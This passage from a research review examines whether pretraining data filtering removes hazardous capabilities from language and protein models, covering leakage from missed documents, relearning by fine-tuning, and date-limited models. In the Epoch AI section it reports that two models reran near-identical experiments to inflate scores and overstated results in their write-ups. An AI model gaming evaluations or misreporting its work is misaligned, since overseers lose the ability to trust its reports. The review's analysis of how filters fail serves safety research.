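This trend is relative, however. The filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered models' loss. An inability argument depends on what a model can do, and a filtered model could fall ever further behind an unfiltered model of the same size yet still eventually learn enough to be dangerous.

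The definition of medicine also matters. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, immunology, virology, pathology and medical genetics as medical. They kept public health, psychiatry and the parts of biochemistry and genetics with no medical use in the training data. Their filter removed most of the science specific to medicine as well as the clinical advice. A developer who wants to remove a narrow hazard usually wants to keep the science around it, which leaves the model with more related knowledge it could use to reconstruct what was removed.

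Bengio and colleagues note that filtering seems to limit capabilities better when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues removed narrower subjects, which may be why theirs are the filtered models that kept scores above chance, although the flaws in their multiple-choice tests could also explain this.

Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to test which kinds of text it distinguished. The filtered models separated medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered ones, but they were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models had only learned to recognise unfamiliar tokens. As with the hidden cities, the question is whether a filter removes a concept or only details about it. Here the filtered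 models seem to have learned a vague concept of medicine as a whole but little about how it is organised.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), from the Swiss university EPFL, has since repeated the comparison of token and document filtering, training its own models of up to about one billion parameters. It also removed medical text. It measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. At the largest size, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 relative to the unfiltered model, and token filtering raised it by 3.04.

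They then added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made their contents less probable. This raised the loss by 4.09, which suggests that filtering alone had left the model with some medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi argue that a model can keep learning a subject even when its training text is carefully selected, because any selection rule only estimates what the model will learn from the remaining text.

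Later training on medical papers brought all the models back to the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. The model with suppression needed about 2.1 million tokens of this text, more than 20 times as much as the model with filtering alone, but both amounts were small. The model with filtering alone needed about 0.1 million tokens, the length of a short book, which can't have taught it much medicine. Its disadvantage presumably came in part from being unfamiliar with the style of medical papers. Unfamiliar style could also explain some of the slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured, so their exam results are an important check.

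### Missed documents and neighbouring subjects

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missed documents directly by deliberately leaving some in. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. Spanish vocabulary is contingent knowledge because it cannot be worked out from English stories, so nearly all the Spanish a filtered model knows must come from stories the filter missed.

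The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories stayed in the data. One per cent of the stories was about seven million tokens. Rathi and Radford found something similar when they deliberately mislabelled some tokens. When nearly all the labels were correct, a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

Shilov and colleagues think that filters will have to become more accurate as models grow, because larger models learn more from each example. They cite research on data poisoning, where the number of poisoned documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models got larger. Rathi and Radford measured the opposite trend, but they say it could reverse if large, capable models learn from the few samples the filter misses, and their largest model is too small to show whether that happens.

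Shilov and colleagues propose a different technique, which labels the unwanted documents, steers what the model learns from them into a small set of weights, and deletes those weights after training. Their term "leakage" refers to information from mislabelled documents that ends up in the other weights, not to composition.

Their second experiment comes closest to removing benign components. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

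After the weak filter, the model's loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 95% less computing power. After the strict filter, the figure was 96%. These are slowdowns of about 20 and 25 times, close to what Rathi and Radford found for whole documents. The two filters differed much more on the neighbouring subjects, where the weak filter was equivalent to training with 7% less computing power and the strict filter to training with 67% less.

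The model could have learned biology from passages about it in some of the neighbouring articles, or inferred it from facts in others. The strict filter removed both sources, but the model's knowledge of biology fell only a little further, so neither source can have contributed much in this case.

Loss is an imprecise measure here because it averages over every token in the test articles, and most of those tokens are ordinary words or common terms. If a model had worked out a handful of specific conclusions, the average would hardly change, but someone who wanted one of those conclusions would not care about the average. Shilov and colleagues say that loss may not reflect how a model performs on real tasks, but their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP.

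### Why the causes stay mixed

When a filtered model answers correctly about medicine, biology or a real hazard, the answer isn't enough to tell whether the model learned it from a passage the filter missed or inferred it. Spanish is an exception because a model could not have learned it by combining documents that contain no Spanish.

Making the filter stricter doesn't solve this. A stricter filter removes more of the hazardous text, but it also removes more harmless text, including some benign components. If the model's score then falls, either change could be the cause. The Wikipedia experiment has this problem, and its result is informative only because the fall was so small. The comparison of document and token filtering has it too, since Rathi and Radford's classifier also removed some non-medical tokens. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the benign components while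 keeping the hazardous text constant, and none of the six groups did this.

When a model trained on filtered text still shows knowledge that the filter was meant to remove, researchers tend to suspect the filter. *Under the Influence* (2026), a recent example, used a test of general facts to compare small models trained on filtered text with models trained on all of it. Of 601 facts with enough support in one corpus, the full model had learned only 52 that the filtered model had not. In a second corpus, the figure was 261 out of 3,221. The paper suggests that the filters missed some noisy data, which is plausible. A model can also infer many everyday facts from related ones, and both models scored poorly overall, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove.

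If a filter removed every harmful document, any hazardous capability the model still showed would have to come from combining benign documents, unless the test was flawed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that if a filter removes an entire set of harmful documents drawn independently of the safe ones, the trained model contains no information about that particular set, but the safe data can still support the harmful task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from benign data that a filter has approved.

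### What small models cannot show

All these experiments tested models that answered immediately or only predicted text. None let a model reason at length in writing before answering, use tools such as search, or try again after a mistake. The experiments therefore cover only what a model combines during training or while answering immediately.

Even within that limit, the models were poorly suited to testing for composition. In the experiments with invented people, models of up to 774 million parameters recalled single facts almost perfectly but joined two facts only about 1% of the time. Most models in the filtering studies were about that size or smaller, so they would probably have shown little compositional leakage whatever their training data contained. GPT-6 Astra, which can join four or five facts without writing out intermediate steps, might be much better at combining facts from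 the same filtered corpus.

This weakens the scaling result in particular. Filtering became more effective as model size increased, but only across a range in which models are still bad at combining facts. The trend could continue, or it could reverse once models become good at combining them. Extrapolating from 1.8 billion parameters to the largest current models assumes that nothing important changes in between, but the tests of silent reasoning show that the ability to combine facts improves.

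The unfiltered models were also weak, which limits how much capability any filter could appear to remove or leave behind. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model passed 50% on the full biology test, but other open models of about the same size already scored between 61% and 72%. A model that has barely learned a subject from documents about it is unlikely to work it out from documents about something else.

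Repeating the experiment with a frontier model would be slow and costly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a developer may not discover that its filtering failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A fair comparison also requires an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered corpus, which doubles the cost of training.

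Rathi and Radford offer one reason for optimism about larger models. A capable model that lacks knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at some length in writing, which would give a developer's monitoring software much more to detect than a quick answer from memory. This helps a company that runs its model on its own servers, but not once the weights are public. It also supports a different safety case, which relies on detecting the model's reasoning rather than on the model being unable to reach the answer.

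## Experiments that remove viruses from the training data of biological models

A study of protein models published in October 2026 varied the benign components while keeping the hazardous material constant, which none of the six text experiments did. Its training documents are protein sequences, and a public database records which organism each one comes from, so researchers can remove every sequence labelled as viral without relying on a classifier. The benign documents are the sequences of bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and the question is how much a model learns about viruses from them.

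### What a biological model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings from the rest. Genome models learn similarly from DNA. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that one of them, Evo 2, learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, much as a text model predicts the next word.

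The model is trained without labels for what each protein does. But evolution has removed most changes that break a protein, so a model that predicts the letters of a sequence well has indirectly learned which changes a protein tolerates. Researchers use this to score mutations. If the model assigns a changed letter a very low probability, the change probably damages the protein. This helps researchers interpret human genetic variants, and it also works on viral proteins.

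In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. They kept viruses that infect bacteria but left out those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because they were about to publish the model's weights and did not want to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with public weights, also left out a large set of viral proteins.

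Excluding viruses from Evo 2's training data seemed to work. Brixi and colleagues found that the model was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and that its scores for mutations in human virus proteins did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When they prompted it to complete such a protein, the results were essentially random. However, there was no version of Evo 2 trained on the same data with the viruses included, so nobody knows how much the exclusion reduced its performance.

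Sequences from different organisms resemble one another because the organisms share ancestors, so a model might learn about viruses without training on viral sequences. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains that restricting a few datasets could reduce the risk without affecting most research if a capability comes from pathogen data, but may achieve little if a model can get the same capability from data on distant organisms.

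### Twenty-three models

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this for the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. Their models followed the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each size on the full corpus of about 49.5 million proteins and on filtered versions of it, but applied only the two strictest filters for the largest size.

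| What the filter removes | Proteins removed | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

A close relative here is a protein from another organism that matches a viral protein in at least 30% of its amino acids over most of its length. The last filter removes about 1.9 million of these. The two strictest filters both remove all the labelled viruses, so any difference between them comes from the relatives.

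The researchers gave the models three tasks. The first was to predict hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that were not in the training data. The second was to rank mutations by their effect. The researchers scored these rankings against laboratory results from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The third task was to identify which amino acids far apart in the chain touch when the protein folds.

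### The effect of filtering

Removing all viruses from the training data made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. The table gives the increase in loss, measured in nats. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the right answer.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss without viruses | Further rise without their relatives | Change in viral mutation score without viruses |
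|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

The change in mutation score is statistically significant only for the two largest models, and the effect of the relatives is significant only for models with at least 150 million parameters. On the folding task, removing viruses from the training data lowered the largest model's precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points.

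Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. The loss on them changed by at most 0.008 nats, and the two largest models became slightly better at the folding task. Training on viruses evidently does little to improve performance on cellular proteins, so filtering viruses out does it little harm.

The rise in loss varied widely across five non-overlapping groups of viral test proteins. In the 650-million-parameter model, 82% of the total rise came from viruses that infect humans but are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. Loss in this group rose by 0.361 nats, compared with 0.070 for the listed pathogens and 0.008 for influenza A. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in the largest model. They were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best.

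A small drop in performance on a listed pathogen could mean that the filtered model had learned about it from other organisms, or that the unfiltered model predicted it poorly to begin with. The second explanation seems more likely in general, because among the larger models, filtering reduced performance most on the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted well. It also means that filtering had the least effect on predictions for some of the viruses that worry people most.

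Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training on the removed families restores the lost performance at modest cost. Brixi and colleagues had raised this risk for Evo 2.

### How much knowledge remains without viruses

Measuring how much the filtered model learned from other organisms requires comparing it with a baseline that has learned nothing. A model that assigned equal probability to all 20 amino acids would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. On a larger set of 7,668 viral proteins, the unfiltered 650-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.189. Removing viruses from the training data raised this by 0.107, and removing their relatives raised it by another 0.040, to 2.336.

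The unfiltered model therefore beat blind guessing by 0.81 nats, and the most strictly filtered model beat it by 0.66 nats, or 82% as much. The unfiltered model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 9 equally likely amino acids, compared with about 10 for the filtered model and 20 for blind guessing.

Most of this leakage is probably very general. Some amino acids are more common than others in all living things, and viral proteins fold according to the same physics as any other protein, so a model could learn these patterns from yeast. The 82% is an upper limit on what non-viral sequences taught the model about viruses, and it is weak evidence of whether the model knows anything specific to them.

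The mutation task is more demanding. On 18 of the viral experiments, the largest unfiltered model scored about 0.257. The most strictly filtered model, whose training data contained no labelled viruses or close relatives of them, scored 0.141, a little over half as much. Neither score is high, and ESM-2 models are known to be weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models.

Some of the mutation experiments measured stability, which is how well a protein holds its shape, and others measured fitness, such as how well a virus grows. In the two larger models, filtering reduced the viral fitness scores more than the stability scores, although the two kinds of experiment also covered different proteins. This is roughly what one would expect if stability depends mostly on rules common to all proteins, while fitness depends more on how a particular virus lives. In the terms used for text,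 stability is closer to derivable knowledge and fitness to contingent knowledge.

### Larger models gain more from the relatives

The comparison between the two strictest filters is the closest so far to a direct measurement of what benign documents contribute. Removing the relatives as well as the viruses did 16% more damage than removing the viruses alone in the 150-million-parameter model, 29% more at 650 million parameters, and 49% more at 3 billion. On the folding task at 650 million parameters, it roughly doubled the damage, from 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points.

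Larger models learned more about viruses from non-viral proteins. Filtering still became more effective with scale, as it did in the text experiments, because the unfiltered model improved faster than the filtered one. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's viral mutation score rose by 0.196, while the score of the model trained without viruses rose by 0.071. The filtered model fell further behind but still improved, as the text models trained without medicine did.

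Longer training helped the filtered model less. Over the last third of training, viral loss fell by 0.010 nats in the most strictly filtered 650-million-parameter model and by 0.037 in the unfiltered one. A model of this size seems to learn most of what it can about viruses from other organisms fairly early in training.

Not all of the 1.9 million relatives are clearly benign. Viruses insert genes into their hosts' genomes, and a database may list such a gene under the host's name. Some of the relatives could therefore be viral sequences with a non-viral label, which would make them more like residual hazardous documents than benign components. Maiwald and colleagues did not separate these sequences from the benign relatives. They also trained each model only once, so the differences between sizes are less certain than the small error margins on each test suggest.

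Transfer between virus families was weak. When the researchers removed only the families that infect humans or other eukaryotes, the 650-million-parameter model predicted most of the remaining families about as well as before. Those predictions should have worsened if the model had learned much about the remaining families from the removed ones. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a similar limit in Evo 2. What the model learned about one viral species carried over readily to others in the same genus, but much less to other genera in the same family.

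### Signals inside a filtered model

A model's predictions may understate what it has learned. Wei and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on mutations in human viruses. The model's own scores had an average correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory results, but predictions based on its internal activity reached about 0.16, similar to an ESM-2 model whose training data included viruses.

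As a control, the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained specifically on DNA sequences, and it reached about 0.10. Most of Evo 2's 0.16 therefore doesn't depend on the model having learned any biology. In a second test, on the severity of influenza strains in mice, Evo 2 reached 0.46 and the text model about 0.26.

Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired some harmful knowledge during training despite the filter. The results are also compatible with Evo 2 having only learned to represent DNA well in general. Such a model would give similar strains similar internal activity, and because similar strains often behave alike, it could be good for comparing viruses without having learned anything about viruses in particular. An otherwise identical model trained with the viruses included would help show how much the filter removed, but none exists.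 Wei and colleagues call the mutation correlations modest and say that their findings don't show a real-world threat.

A model can also recognise viruses as unusual even if it has learned little about them. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that protein models place viral proteins between familiar cellular proteins and random strings of amino acids. ESM3-open does much the same, and Bigot and colleagues could still use its internal activity to separate viral from cellular proteins. The text models trained without medicine could still recognise medical text too.

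### What carries over to text

The protein experiments suggest that compositional leakage can happen without planted clues. A filter removed every labelled virus from a real corpus, but the remaining harmless documents still improved the model's predictions about viruses, and the improvement was greater in larger models. This effect is not obviously specific to proteins, and documents about ordinary physiology should similarly help a text model predict medical writing.

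The size of the effect doesn't carry over to language models, because facts in prose connect through arguments rather than resemblance. Related proteins have similar sequences because they are altered copies of the same ancestor, so a protein model can fill a gap by analogy with the nearest relatives. In contrast, the birth notice and the school newsletter that together reveal that Ada and Tomas are cousins don't resemble each other, or a statement that two people are cousins.

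Benign documents that contribute to a hazardous capability are much harder to find in text than in sequence data. Maiwald and colleagues found the related sequences with standard software that measures sequence similarity, and removing them did almost no harm to performance elsewhere. A similar search through a text corpus would find documents that use the same words as the hazardous ones, but it would miss a general chemistry chapter that supplies one step of an argument.

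The weak transfer between virus families is also poor evidence that text models can't fill large gaps in their training data. Much of what distinguishes one family from another is an accident of evolutionary history, so, like Spanish vocabulary, it mostly has to be learned from examples rather than deduced. Unlike ESM-2 models, text models can also write out intermediate steps and check a guess against another fact, so they may reach conclusions that resemble nothing in their training data.

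## Observation: can models reach discoveries missing from their training data?

A date-limited model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen year. The cutoff excludes every later discovery without anyone having to judge which documents are hazardous. The training data still contains much of the earlier work that those discoveries built on. For example, Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines answered a question that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in a 1928 textbook. If a model trained on text up to 1930 gives Turing's answer, either it worked out the answer or its training data included a later document.

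In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test in which a developer would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), summarises a *Nature* article about teams that have since tried something similar without coming close to passing.

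A date cutoff is much cruder than a filter. A model with a 1930 cutoff lacks almost a century of harmless science that a filtered model trained today would keep. So if a date-limited model fails to reach a discovery, that is weak evidence that a filtered model would fail too. A success would be stronger evidence that a filtered model could succeed, because it would show that a model can combine real documents into a conclusion that none of them contains.

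### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, which are out of copyright in the United States. They knew of no larger date-limited model and planned to release one at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 that summer. But *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), a paper from October, lists the known date-limited models, and none is larger than talkie.

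Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same design and amount of computing power. The twin does better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 cuts its lead by about half. The two models are similar in basic language comprehension and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain some of the remaining gap.

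They also tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They gave each model 100 attempts at every problem in a standard set of Python programming problems, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, although larger versions did slightly better. Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

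This inference is very small, but it combines new and old knowledge. The rules of Python are conventions that nobody in 1930 could have worked out, so the prompt had to supply them. The model could have learned from old text that subtraction undoes addition. A user who gives a filtered model one missing fact and lets it infer the rest relies on the same ability.

Levine and colleagues also suggest asking such models for later inventions, like Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or the 1942 patent for photocopying. Talkie is at a disadvantage on Turing's problem because its corpus is almost entirely English and the textbook that posed the problem was in German.

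### Later documents in old corpora

A correct answer is evidence of discovery only if no document from after the cutoff reached the training data. Talkie's developers used a document-level filter to keep out text from after 1930, but it missed some. When they asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and three laws from his first term, two of them with the wrong year. A shrewd reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, then governor of New York, but couldn't have deduced the names of the laws. Zhang reports that the model could also sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

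Contingent facts like these help detect missed documents, because a model can hardly know them any other way. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea in *A Language Model from 1913*. They had trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 historical events from Wikipedia timelines and kept the 1,744 that a modern model could explain and date without seeing the year. They then asked five date-limited models about each event, and the modern model graded the answers.

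Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct fact that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the year. The table gives the results for the chat versions of the three strongest models. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, created GPT-1900.

| Model | Last year of data | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
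|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Talkie's 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. This rate can understate leakage, because the models also fail to recall many of the events they were supposed to learn about. If talkie recalls leaked events as readily as earlier ones, its corpus contains something about roughly 0.9/53.3, or 1.7%, of the later events. The same calculation gives about 3% for TypewriterLM. These estimates may be too high, because some of the answers that passed the relaxed standard may have been lucky guesses. They may also be too low, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an ordinary one and is harder to recall.

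Luo and colleagues traced two leaks to dating errors. Their filter relied on library records, which sometimes date a periodical by the year it first appeared. A series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 therefore passed the filter, including a later volume that mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. The journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789, also passed, and an early version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues couldn't find the source of a third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

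Liu had similar trouble with a much smaller model of classical Chinese, which has 983 million parameters and an intended cutoff of 1840. The first version of the corpus dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Liu then rebuilt the corpus and searched it for the names and dates that the new cleaning rules were meant to remove. The search found almost nothing, but this confirmed only that the rules had run. A search for other signs of later text found at least four books written after 1840, along with later prefaces and editors' notes.

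None of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed this leftover material. A developer who filters out hazardous documents could be misled in the same way if they check the corpus with the word list used to build the filter or rely on tests of the finished model.

### A partial answer about light

Hla made the most direct attempt at rediscovery, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. The project aimed to get a model trained only on pre-1900 text to arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to Zhang, Hla described physical observations to the model and asked it to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint blue light can do this when bright red light can't, which is hard to explain if light is only a wave. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets, or quanta.

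The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, but the model couldn't develop it further. Most of its other answers failed, and it usually imitated the language of old physics books without grasping how the phenomena were related.

One good phrase among many failures is weak evidence of discovery. Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so nineteenth-century books already contained a related idea. Hla also knew which observations had led to the breakthrough, and the prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, an important step towards general relativity. Luo and colleagues point out that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern language models, so some twentieth-century physics could have entered at that stage, even if the original corpus was clean.

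Zhang also describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that avoids the problem of old documents. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model data on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from the data, but it produced a different, incorrect law for each system instead of one law for all of them. This suggests that a model can find patterns in its data without finding the principle behind them.

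### Zahavy's argument about new hypotheses

Hla's model may have been too small, but Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models have a deeper limitation. Zahavy thinks they are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction (reasoning to an explanation) that produces new scientific principles.

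The main example is general relativity. Einstein had very little data calling for a new theory. Experiments had confirmed Newton's theory with great precision, and astronomers hoped to explain the one known exception, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, with an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through space, who would feel exactly what a person standing on Earth feels. This led him to the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable.

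It took Einstein years to turn this and a few other principles into equations, partly because he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrongly rejected a nearly correct version in 1913. Zahavy concedes that a current language model could plausibly derive the equations, and even catch such errors, if someone supplied the principles. The model would have difficulty coming up with the principles, because Einstein drew on imagined physical experience that no text contained. Zahavy suggests that a model might need a realistic simulation of the world where it can experiment.

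According to the news site The Decoder, Zahavy also concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, which means choosing the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. The supposed limit is that they cannot invent a kind of cause that nobody has described before.

Zahavy argues from the history of one theory and reports no experiments on models, so "structurally incapable" seems too strong. Even if the claim is right, it should not reassure a developer much. A filter that removes hazardous documents leaves the principles of modern physics, chemistry and biology in the corpus, and much of what it removes are conclusions people reached by applying those principles. Reconstructing these conclusions would mostly take deduction and ordinary abduction, which Zahavy thinks models can do.

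### A training method the models had not seen

Frontier models are far more capable than talkie, and their training data also has a cutoff date, so researchers can test them on discoveries published later. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. The test used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

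Epoch asked each model to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access. Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain if judged generously, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol knew. Epoch puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

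Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance, and they overstated the results in their write-ups. If a model made similar claims about a reconstructed hazard, a user without expertise would have trouble telling whether they were true.

Before Epoch finished its write-up, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did worse than the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

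These later results make the first ones harder to interpret. Sol and Fable 5 may have lacked the idea, but models that had it also failed, so carrying it out was evidently a large part of the difficulty. The failures are somewhat reassuring about practical capability, because a model that reconstructs a method may still be unable to make it work. They are much weaker evidence that models can't reconstruct the missing knowledge.

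The task was also very open, since nobody told the models what kind of method to look for. In contrast, a person trying to get hazardous knowledge from a filtered model usually knows what they want and can ask for it in small steps. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies with equally open tasks, in which AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

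### Proofs of long-open problems

Models have done much better in mathematics. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching through possibilities. But it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature, which makes it a good example of composition, where a model combines public ideas to reach a new conclusion.

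In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. The theorem shows that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof-checking program Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

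Nobody had proved these results before, so the proofs cannot have been in the training data. The results are clean evidence that current AI systems can derive knowledge missing from their data, including some that human experts had failed to derive for decades. If a filter removed known theorems from a corpus but left the surrounding textbooks in place, a system that can settle the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture could probably prove many of them again. The theory of closure established that a perfect reasoner could recover such theorems, but in 2026 recovery by actual models became a realistic concern.

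The proofs are much less informative about contingent knowledge, because a proof starts from premises the reader already has and needs no new observations. In most sciences, good reasoning from known premises can still lead to a wrong answer. In 1846, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by calculating where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune near that position. He later explained a drift in Mercury's orbit in much the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, doesn't exist. Astronomers spent decades looking for it, and only observation could show which of his two inferences was right.

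Ideas are also unusually quick and easy to test in mathematics. A proof checker rejects a faulty step immediately, so a system can try many approaches and keep whichever one works. There is no such checker for laboratory procedures, so if a model suggests ten plausible ones, somebody would have to run the experiments to find out which work.

An open conjecture also helps a system by stating exactly what to prove or disprove. In Zahavy's terms, the system needs only deduction once it has the premises and the goal. But someone who asks a filtered model a precise question also provides a goal, so this difference is less reassuring than the lack of easy feedback. A success rate is also hard to estimate from the proofs, since announcements of solved problems leave out how many others the systems tried and failed to solve.

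### Small old models and large new ones

Failures by today's date-limited models are weak evidence about what a frontier model could reconstruct. On a standard test of common sense that Luo and colleagues used, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as the largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at 48.8%. Even GPT-4, a much stronger model, could rarely combine two facts without writing out its reasoning. Talkie would probably have missed most multi-step discoveries even if its corpus contained the groundwork.

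Developers can make these models larger, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much more capable than talkie but still far less capable than the systems that proved theorems in 2026.

Frontier models, by contrast, can reason well enough for a serious test, but their training data already includes nearly every known discovery, and newer training data soon includes the rest. Epoch's test lost much of its value as a test of discovery when models whose training data included SDPO came out. Open mathematical problems stay useful for longer because nobody has written down the answers, but they mainly test derivation.

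A more recent cutoff would be a compromise. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, which researchers built to stop financial forecasts from relying on hindsight. The largest of these models has only 4 billion parameters. A developer could train a much larger model on text up to, for example, 2015 and ask it about the discoveries of the next ten years. But the cutoff would be hard to enforce for web pages because people keep editing them. A page first published in 2012 may contain a paragraph added in 2020, much as a periodical that began in 1882 can contain news from 1918.

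## How to measure compositional leakage

None of the experiments so far measured how much of a filtered text model's remaining knowledge came from combining harmless documents and how much from documents the filter missed or from good guessing. Six designs can each separate some of these causes. Several of them also help with the most direct method, which is to train otherwise identical models with and without the benign components.

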